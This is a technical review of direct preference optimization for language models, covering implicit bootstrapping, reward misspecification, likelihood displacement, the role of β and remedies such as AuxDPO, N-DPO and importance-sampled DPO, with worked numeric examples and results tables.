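Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

Here s′ is the text after adding token a. V(s′) sums over every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that no training example contains at that point. In an appendix to the scaling-laws paper, Rafailov and colleagues suggest that direct alignment algorithms therefore suffer from a known problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner can overestimate the value of an action it never tries, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. They call the DPO version implicit bootstrapping and add that a small β makes it worse, because V then approaches the maximum over all tokens.

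A small β preserves most of an overestimate but nearly ignores an underestimate. Suppose that a state has three possible next tokens, with reference probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. All three have a true value of 0, counting what follows them, but the third is untested and the model wrongly values it at 2. The state's value should be 0, but the estimate is 0.22 at β = 10, close to the average under the reference policy. It rises to 0.49 at β = 1 and 1.77 at β = 0.1. If the error were −2 instead, the estimate at β = 0.1 would be about −0.01.

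This is more an interpretation than a separate mechanism. When the per-token rewards are summed, the intermediate V terms cancel. The V term for the starting state also cancels between the two responses, as Z did, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. Bootstrapping normally updates a Q-value toward a target computed from other Q-values. DPO never does this, and the Bellman equation holds by construction for any policy. The appendix does not test the idea experimentally.

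Some evidence suggests that the token-level reading is still useful. In the Q-function paper, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's implicit rewards identified the erroneous tokens and hardly changed for the others. They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and so searches for a high implicit value. With five beams, the win rate over the dataset's preferred summaries was 10 to 15% higher than with one. With more beams, it fell and the summaries became extremely long. The wider search found outputs that the model overvalued, as the bootstrapping account predicts, but one would expect the same of any imperfect reward.

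### Rewards the model cannot represent

All the arguments so far involve some gap in the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue that DPO can fail even with unlimited, clean data and perfect optimization. DPO's derivation uses the exact optimal policy π_opt, which is attainable in general only if the model can set the probability of each response independently of the others. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, Gopalan points out that a model with several billion weights can't do this for every possible prompt and response. The implicit rewards it can express are a small subset of all possible rewards, and the true reward is probably not among them.

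A model is misspecified if it can't express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks, from the rewards the model can express, the one that best predicts the comparisons, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Different mixtures of the same comparisons therefore lead to different policies, which wouldn't happen if the model could express the true reward.

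Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ, which starts at zero:

π = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / Z

Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the policy can't favour both over the third. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO sets θ = 1/β to match people's preference for the first 73% of the time. At β = 10, this makes the second response, which is the best, less likely than the first and cuts the average true reward from 1 to 0.97. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the second instead, DPO sets θ = −1/(2β), and the average rises to about 1.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also lower θ. It could not reduce the average true reward, since it can always leave the policy unchanged.

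DPO moves θ the wrong way only when the comparison of the first and third responses is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. This can happen even though the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so good coverage by the reference policy does not prevent the failure.

The wider theory relies on a large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference for linear approximations to hold, but overoptimization is worst when the policy drifts far from the reference. The three-response example does not need the approximation, because its margins are exactly proportional to θ. However, its quality either rises or falls from the start, depending on the mixture, so it can explain a bad end point more easily than a rise followed by a decline.

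Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an adjustable offset δ, and the margin becomes

m = βu + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)

Without a constraint, the offsets could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes them unless they lie in directions of reward that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least close to the reference policy. These directions also form a null space, but of a matrix of the model's gradients that is unrelated to the comparison matrix Q. In the example, the constraint forces the first two responses to have equal offsets. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with θ = −1/(2β) then reproduce the true rewards exactly, whatever the mixture of comparisons.

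Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, and it had the best result in almost every comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model ranks good answers above bad ones, training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the smallest model about 8% worse, while AuxDPO made it 18% better.

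They also varied how much of the network they trained, with 20 random seeds per setting. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which supports their explanation because the model can express the least in those settings.

The implementation follows the theory less closely than the results suggest. In a model with billions of parameters, the gradients of the few responses in a batch are almost certainly linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The implementation for large models therefore enforces the constraint softly within each batch and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. Some of the gain may have another source, such as offsets that absorb noisy labels. The tests also measured accuracy but not how quality changes with KL, so they don't establish that misspecification causes overoptimization.

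### From separate parameters to real networks

The null-space proposition and Fisch and colleagues' corollary both assume that each response's probability can vary freely. In such a policy, training on one prompt would not affect any other, and responses absent from the training data would keep their proportions to one another. DPO's benefits in practice come from parameters that many responses share, and much of the damage presumably does too. The proofs show which outcomes the loss allows, but which of them a training run reaches depends on how the network generalizes.

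Fisch and colleagues assume more parameters than the data need, while Gopalan and colleagues assume too few. Both assumptions can hold for the same model. A model with 8 billion parameters can fit 92,000 comparisons almost perfectly and still be unable to set the probabilities of 10^94 responses independently. Misspecification should show most clearly when data are plentiful or trainable parameters are few, and unbounded margins when data are scarce and trainable parameters are many.

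The explanations also predict different effects from changes to the training:

| Explanation | Should reduce the decline | Should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Comparing more responses per prompt | More labels for the same pairs |
| Unbounded margins | More labels for the same pairs, or a loss with a finite target | A larger model |
| Overvalued untested tokens | Comparing responses that the current policy writes, or a larger β | More labels for the same pairs |
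| Misspecification | A larger model, or a better mixture of pairs | More data in the same mixture |

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, quality declined even with IPO, so unbounded margins can't be the only cause. They got better results from pairs that the policy might have written itself, which a shortage of relevant comparisons or overvalued tokens could explain equally well. The larger Pythia models did better, which is consistent with misspecification, but larger models may also generalize better from the same comparisons.

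A gold reward model would allow a cleaner test, because it can label as many pairs as an experiment needs. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and labels of this kind drive DPO's margins toward infinity. Drawing several labels per pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities would give the margins a finite target. An experimenter could then separately vary the number of responses per prompt, the mixture of pairs and the size of the model.

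## When preferred answers lose probability

During DPO training, the log-probability of the preferred answers often falls. That of the rejected answers falls faster, so the margin grows and the loss drops as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and defined it as a decrease in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss.

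Researchers commonly find that preferred answers lose probability during DPO training. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers that report it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, answers outside the pair must gain it. Researchers disagree about whether this is harmful.

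### Why a fall can be expected

The argument that it is normal comes from the Q-function paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Average the implicit reward over answers sampled from the reference policy:

average over π_ref of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side contains the forward KL, which is zero when training starts and positive once the policy differs from the reference. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers roughly resemble samples from it. Their average implicit reward is then about −β times the forward KL, so it must fall below zero during training.

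The example with responses A, B and C shows how this can happen while a policy improves. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the best policy at β = 0.5 gives them 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. The log-probability of A rises by 0.73, and those of B and C each fall by 1.27. Averaged over answers sampled from the reference, 60% of which are B or C, log-probability falls by 0.47, although the expected true reward doubles.

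Results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarization data were consistent with this argument. When the model had supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell during DPO. Without it, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero.

In the scaling-laws paper, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against an approximation of the forward KL, the fall in the implicit reward of held-out preferred answers. Win rates rose at first and declined later, much as they did against reverse KL. The researchers concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement.

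The fall is "needed" under their assumptions, but this is a weak claim because any change to the policy, good or bad, raises the forward KL. The size of the fall shows how far the policy has moved but not where the probability went. The Q-function paper itself warns that DPO lowers the probability of all the data in favour of extrapolated answers, which could cause overfitting. The argument also applies only if the preferred answers are distributed like the reference policy's own. If a developer samples both answers of each pair from the reference, the identity fixes only the average change over the two, and the probability of the preferred one may rise or fall.

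Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped pattern in larger models. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and scored the outputs on 433 prompts with a reward model. A higher likelihood for the preferred answers did not reliably raise the win probability, and a quadratic curve fitted the relation with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models with higher likelihoods were better at factual recall, while somewhat lower likelihoods were associated with more varied output and better results on new prompts.

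Shi and colleagues also identified two signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which means that other tokens are taking probability from those in the preferred answers. The other is a drop in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random. Unlike the training loss, both measures tracked the decline in quality.

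### Training on one word

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They first tested a minimal case in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts.

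| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token, before → lowest point | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mostly forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

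The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. The fall to 0.03 for "Yes" is benign, since the model just switched to another spelling. The other falls are partly catastrophic. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models without supervised fine-tuning, so the forward-KL argument can't be the whole explanation. Limited model capacity and interference between many examples can't be the whole explanation either, because an 8-billion-parameter model had one token to learn.

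Razin and colleagues base their explanation on how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector h, and each token's score is the inner product of h and that token's own vector, called its unembedding. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction, whether or not it resembles the preferred token.

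In a made-up example, each answer has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for plainness. "No" is at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1), and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), which points toward agreement because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No". A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", two such steps lower "No" to 0.13 and raise "Yes" to 0.87. The log-ratio gap between "No" and "Never" grows to 4, and at β = 1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

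In Gemma-2B, the difference between the two words' unembeddings has a component of 3.14 perpendicular to the unembedding of "No" and only 0.16 along it. Razin and colleagues also prove that a preferred token can't lose probability in this one-prompt setting if the hidden vector h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change. Displacement here therefore requires h to change during training, as it does in real networks.

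### Scoring pairs by similarity

For answers of many tokens, the same analysis yields a score for each training pair. Let H(y) be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes before each token of an answer y. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − H(y_w) · H(y_w)

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, in which case the theory predicts a larger drop in the preferred answer's probability.

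Razin and colleagues tested this on two general preference datasets with three models. They sorted the pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the groups' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement. High-scoring pairs severely reduced the probability of the preferred answers, while low-scoring pairs increased it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

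Answer length may explain part of this success. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time in Llama-3-8B), so a longer rejected answer raises the score. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version of the score that uses averages instead of sums.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

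Their most worrying result concerns safety training. They trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse unsafe prompts. For every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two answers from each model. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

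On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of the Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of the Llama model from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. In one example, the Llama model had refused twice to write an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs are like "No" over "Never" but with longer answers, and training on them lowered the probability of refusing. Training only on pairs of non-refusals had the same effect.

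They then compared remedies, including adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Most of these pairs contain one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Training | Log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 | fell sharply |
| DPO plus supervised loss | +20 | +29 | did not fall |
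| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −46 | −28 | rose the most of the three |

In the last row, the preferred answers lost a great deal of probability, but the models still refused more often, presumably because the lost probability went to other refusals. The experiment is evidence that displacement can undo safety training, but also that the log-probability of the preferred answers is a poor measure of whether it has.

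The set-up is also unfavourable to DPO, because a developer who knew which answers were refusals would have little reason to train on pairs in which both were. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction-following. Displacement is more likely to do harm where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics or reasoning, where almost all the probability that a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones.

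### Late declines

Displacement can also begin partway through training. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it while the two unseen answers gained.

Yan and colleagues trace this decline to the loss's gradients. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the preferred answer's by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). If the preferred answer has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.005, that factor is 100, and it grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer. They argue that DPO therefore mostly suppresses rejected answers, which also lowers the probability of preferred answers that share tokens with them. But when the gradients are taken with respect to log-probabilities, they are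 always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the imbalance alone can't explain why a preferred answer declines. The explanation must also involve the tokens and parameters that the two answers share.

### DPO-Positive and other floors under the preferred answer

Several remedies act directly on the preferred answer's probability. The simplest adds a supervised loss, −α log π(y_w), to DPO's loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues show in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that this term is hard to tune. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes the preferred answer's probability up 20 times as hard as DPO's loss does at the start of training. DPO's push then shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised push stays constant.

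Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty in 2024, called DPO-Positive. With r(y_w) for the preferred answer's implicit reward, its loss is

−log σ(m − λ · max(0, −r(y_w)))

DPO-Positive's penalty is zero, and its loss equals DPO's, as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the preferred answer falls below that level, the penalty reduces the margin. For example, take β = 1 and λ = 5, and suppose the preferred answer has lost 1 nat of log-probability and the rejected answer has lost 5. The margin is 4, so DPO's loss is 0.02. DPO-Positive subtracts 5 from the margin, which leaves −1 and a loss of 1.31, higher than the 0.69 at the start of training.

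Cho and colleagues object that the penalty does not change where the loss is lowest, because the loss still falls to zero, as in DPO, when the rejected answer's probability reaches zero. In the example, DPO-Positive's loss ends below its starting value whenever the rejected answer's log-probability falls more than six times as far as the preferred answer's. The objection matters less for large λ. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values from 5 to 500. At 500, the rejected answer's log-probability would have to fall more than 501 times as far.

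Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained policy (weight λ) and the reference policy (weight 1 − λ). This average can't reach zero, so suppressing the rejected answer can't lower the loss without limit. For a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the preferred answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or at least half when λ = 0.5.

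### Keeping the pair's total constant

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, constrain the two answers together. Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalized probabilities, π̄(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it keeps one answer from dominating merely because it is shorter. N-DPO computes DPO's loss with these probabilities and adds the penalty

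λ · (log [(π̄(y_w) + π̄(y_l)) / (π̄_ref(y_w) + π̄_ref(y_l))])²

The penalty is zero when the pair has the same total as under the reference policy, and it grows as the total moves away from that value in either direction. If the total stays constant while the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, the preferred answer's own probability must rise.

The earlier policy that gave A 0.0985, B 0.01 and C 0.8915 had the same DPO loss as the best policy, even though its answers were much worse. It lowers the total probability of A and B from 0.70 to 0.11, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.35 to its loss of 0.31. A policy with the same ratio between A and B but the original total gives A 0.64, B 0.06 and C 0.30. Its penalty is zero, and its expected true reward is 0.64 instead of 0.10.

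Im and colleagues justify the penalty by the normalizing sum Z, which cancels out of DPO's loss and so leaves the rewards without a fixed zero point. But a language model's probabilities add up to 1 whatever the loss, and the theory doesn't require a pair's total probability to stay constant. In the example, the best policy raises it from 0.70 to 0.92. The penalty is better understood as a cautious assumption that answers outside the pair should keep the same total probability unless the data support changing it.

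They compared the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval2 scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4, with a judge model picking the winner. The last column is the average change in accuracy across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. SimPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference policy, uses length-normalized probabilities and sets a target margin. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO.

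| Method | AlpacaEval2, length-controlled (%) | Average benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.84 | – |
| DPO | 21.72 | −3.25 |
| N-DPO | 24.97 | +3.04 |
| SimPO | 26.74 | +1.14 |
| N-SimPO | 25.54 | +3.69 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.92 | +1.38 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 4.12 | +0.53 |

N-DPO scores 3.25 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval2, a relative gain of about 15%. The paper's abstract reports a relative gain of more than 20%, which doesn't match these figures. The results on the other benchmarks are arguably more interesting, because DPO lowered the model's scores and N-DPO raised them. N-SimPO did better than SimPO on those benchmarks but slightly worse on AlpacaEval2.

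DPO-Positive and the supervised loss both scored lower on AlpacaEval2 than the untrained model. The supervised loss scored only 4.12, and the model trained with it ranked just 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Results this poor probably reflect a bad run more than a bad method. The appendix lists hyperparameter searches for DPO, SimPO and their normalized versions, but none for DPO-Positive or the supervised loss.

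N-DPO also had the advantage of a larger search, with up to 45 combinations of settings against 9 for DPO. Length normalization may explain some of the gain too. In a separate test on the Llama model, length-normalized DPO without the penalty scored 28.50 and N-DPO scored 29.41. These scores can't be combined with those in the main comparison, where N-DPO scored 24.97.

One N-DPO result looks like a misprint. The table of how accurately each model's implicit reward ranks pairs lists N-DPO on Mistral-7B at 94.28% on UltraFeedback, against 80.73% for DPO. But 94.28 is also that model's score on the older AlpacaEval1 benchmark, and the appendix gives its UltraFeedback accuracy as 83% to 85%. On the Llama model, accuracy rose from 74.71% with DPO to 77.20% with N-DPO.

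### A few tokens carry most of the fall

Im and colleagues also measured which tokens lose probability. After DPO, the log-probability of most tokens in the Llama model had changed by less than 2.5 nats. But the token that fell most in each answer had typically lost about 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times less likely. In Mistral-7B, tokens that had lost more than 2 nats made up 5% of all tokens and, based on the counts and averages in the paper, accounted for about two thirds of the net fall. In OLMo-7B, 2% of tokens accounted for about the same share. Many were full stops, newlines and common words such as "the".

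This helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred answers become less likely. If a token's probability drops from one in a hundred to one in two million, the model's writing barely changes, but every recorded answer that contains the token at that point loses about 10 nats of log-probability.

In the Llama model, N-DPO made these extreme drops much smaller and left the other tokens about as they were. The penalty's gradient is largest for the least likely tokens, so it acts mainly on them. The other two models fit this account less well, because the average token's log-probability fell more under N-DPO than under DPO, by 0.48 nats against 0.30 in Mistral and 0.38 against 0.16 in OLMo. This may be because N-DPO's chosen learning rate was about three times DPO's in both cases. N-DPO still beat DPO on AlpacaEval2 and on the benchmark average for both models, so a smaller fall in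 likelihood can't explain its advantage there.

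## What the beta coefficient controls in practice

In DPO's loss, β only multiplies the log-ratio gap u before the logistic function turns the product into a predicted preference. The loss has no KL term. In the objective from which DPO is derived, however, β is the coefficient of a KL penalty, and each nat of divergence subtracts β units of reward. That penalty makes raising β seem like the simplest way to prevent overoptimization.

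The price and the scale agree when the data record how divided people are. A 73% preference gives a margin of 1 and so a gap of 1/β, as in the KL-penalized optimum. With only one label per pair, though, DPO fits the label as if it were certain. Giving a label 99% probability takes a margin of about 4.6, and the gap this requires grows as β shrinks. The last two columns show the average change in log-probability per token if the preferred answer gains as much as the rejected one loses:

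| β | Gap u for 99% | Change per token, two 50-token answers | Change per token, two 500-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

At low β, it may be impossible to split the required margin evenly between raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected answer's, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference policy gives a 50-token preferred answer a log-probability of −60, that answer can gain at most 60 nats. At β = 0.01, the other 400 nats of a 460-nat margin have to come from making the rejected answer less likely, which tends to lower the probability of preferred answers that resemble it.

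### Drift that slows but never stops

On separable data, where some policy could rank the preferred answer first in every pair, β slows the growth of the margins but doesn't limit it. With one parameter per answer and plain gradient descent, the margin on a single pair after a training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) satisfies

m + e^m − 1 = 2β²t

and the gap u is m/β:

| Training time t | u at β = 0.5 | u at β = 0.1 | u at β = 0.01 |
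|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 29 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 76 | 290 |
| 10,000,000 | 31 | 122 | 760 |

The policy with β = 0.5 drifts fastest at first because the gradient starts at β/2. The order later reverses because at low β the margin is still small and the loss can still decrease more. The gaps never stop growing. Once the margin is large, each hundredfold increase in training time adds about 4.6/β to the gap, which is 9 nats at β = 0.5 and 46 at β = 0.1.

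This reversal may explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates low values with aggressive updates, while *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller β as weakening the preference signal and a larger one as risking overly aggressive updates. Most DPO runs use Adam-type optimizers, which divide each gradient by its typical recent size. This largely cancels the factor of β/2 at the start of training, so in practice a low β usually means more drift, as it did in the seven-value sweep by Rafailov and colleagues.

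To some extent, a developer can therefore choose between raising β and stopping earlier. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues trained DPO on summaries at several values of β, including 0.01, 1 and 100. Checkpoints from the different values fell on roughly one curve of quality against KL. With β = 0.01 the policy easily went past the peak, and with β = 100 it stayed so close to the reference that it had difficulty reaching the peak. A β near 1 did best. This suggests that β mostly determines which part of the curve a run covers and does little to raise the peak.

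With some other losses, β does set a limit. Tang and colleagues distinguish losses whose gradient only fades as the margin grows, such as DPO's, from losses whose gradient reaches zero or reverses, such as the hinge loss and IPO's squared loss. In their example, three answers start out equally likely, and the comparisons prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y1 to y3. DPO pushes the probability of y1 toward 1 at every β. IPO at β = 1 stops at probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 for y1, y2 and y3. At β = 0.1 it stops only when y1 has a probability of 0.999, so the limit can be very loose.

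### A penalty that works only near the start

Although DPO's loss has no KL term, it does hold the policy back a little. Tang and colleagues show how by expanding the loss around the reference policy, where u is zero. For DPO the expansion is

log(1 + e^(−βu)) ≈ log 2 − βu/2 + β²u²/8

The linear term falls as the gap widens, so it drives learning from preferences. The squared term is smallest at u = 0, so it pulls the policy back toward the reference. Any smooth loss in the family has approximately this form near u = 0, and IPO's loss has it exactly. Matching the coefficients makes DPO behave like IPO with half the β, so DPO should need twice the β for the same restraint. In the experiments, quality peaked at a β of about 1 with IPO's squared loss and about 10 with most of the others.

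The approximation fails at large margins. At a margin of 4.6, the approximate loss is 1.03 and rising, while the true loss is 0.01 and still falling.

Even near the reference, the squared term imitates the KL penalty only for answers that the current policy writes. Write ℓ(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and draw two answers independently from the current policy. Their gap is ℓ(y1) − ℓ(y2), and if the two samples stay fixed, the gradient of u²/2 is

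(ℓ(y1) − ℓ(y2)) · (∇log π(y1) − ∇log π(y2))

Multiplying this out gives four products. In two of them, both factors come from the same answer, and each of these averages to the gradient of the reverse KL. The other two combine factors from different answers and average to zero, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π over its own samples zero. The squared term's gradient is therefore twice the KL gradient, and changing β can offset the factor of two. The labels don't affect this result, since swapping winner and loser leaves u² unchanged.

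But DPO's pairs are fixed in advance. If the answers came from the reference policy, the mixed products stop averaging to zero as soon as the policy changes. The average of u²/2 over such pairs is the variance of ℓ across the reference policy's answers, which doesn't depend on the average of ℓ. So if every answer in the data becomes ten times less likely, the squared term stays at zero.

The penalty can miss a large drift, as the example with answers A, B and C shows. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Suppose the policy drifts to 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93, and the data contain only A over B. The ratio of A to B has not changed, so the gap and the penalty are both zero, although the KL divergence is 0.89 nats. About 13% of pairs sampled from the drifted policy would match C with A or B. These pairs have a gap of plus or minus 3.4, so the penalty would detect the drift.

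Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, derive the same gradient as a sum of two terms and warn that one of them lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. That term does so on its own, but the other cancels this effect on average. The squared term only fails to resist a general fall in the data's probability.

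Tang and colleagues first compared the squared term with KL in an artificial case where the reference policy and the data distribution are mixtures of three bell curves, and the policy is the reference shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. The squared term had several minima, some at large shifts, so reducing it could leave the policy far from the reference in KL. They then tracked both quantities while training a language model on summaries. When β was large, the two moved together. KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the squared term from about 0.03 to 3, so a small absolute rise in the squared term allowed a rise about ten times as large in KL. When β was small and the policy drifted quickly, the relation was much weaker, so the squared term did less to limit the drift.

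### Reweighting the data to match the current policy

Training on fresh answers from the current policy would restore the match, but those answers need labels, usually from an explicit reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) avoids fresh samples by replacing the KL penalty with a supervised loss on existing data.

Nguyen and colleagues keep DPO's loss and reweight the pairs. Their method, IS-DAAs, multiplies the loss on each pair by

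w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

This weighting is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. A pair gets double weight if the current policy would write it twice as often as the reference policy. If the answers came from the reference policy and cover everything the current policy might write, the weighted average over the old pairs equals the average over new ones. The squared term then has the same gradient as the KL again.

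They illustrate this with four possible actions, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference policy and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For each β between 0.05 and 1, they trained a policy to imitate the KL-penalized optimum and measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Without weights, the similarity was high at β near 1, but it dropped quickly as β shrank and could become negative. With weights, it stayed high across the whole range of β.

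At the optimal policies, the unweighted similarity is about 0.91 for β = 1 and −0.04 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the probability of the action with reward 0.5 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03, so a KL penalty would raise it. The squared term instead lowers it further, because the probabilities of the two worthless actions have fallen much more, which makes this action too likely relative to the average over the reference policy's choices.

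For whole answers, the weights vary so much that a few pairs could dominate a training step. If a policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 130, and if it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is 0.006. Nguyen and colleagues limit the weights with a constant ε. They print the formula as max(w, ε), which sets a floor and leaves the huge weights in place, but this is almost certainly a misprint for the cap min(w, ε). The abstract describes clipping "to a maximum value", and according to the discussion of results, larger values of ε permit larger updates. Of the values they tried, log ε = 1, or a cap of about 2.7, gave the highest win rate, about 92%, and also the highest KL.

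The main test compared a weighted version of DPO (IS-DPO) with plain DPO, DPO plus a supervised loss (RPO), DPO with a length correction, and χ-PO, which adds a χ² penalty (a stricter measure of drift) to the KL penalty. Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on the TL;DR summaries for two epochs at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. A gold reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama labelled the summary pairs and judged the results.

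At β = 0.01, every method except IS-DPO and χ-PO overoptimized. The competing methods tended to reach their best win rates after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO improved or held steady, and its KL stopped growing at about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO had both a higher KL and a higher win rate than the others, so its weights do more than hold the policy back. The reported KL values may be much too high, because the formula that Nguyen and colleagues print for estimating KL has one ratio upside down, and their code may have the same error.

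On general chat data, where they trained for one epoch at β = 0.05, the gains were smaller:

| Method | Anthropic dialogues, reward-model win rate (%) | Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4 win rate (%) | AlpacaEval2 (%) | MT-Bench (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χ-PO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
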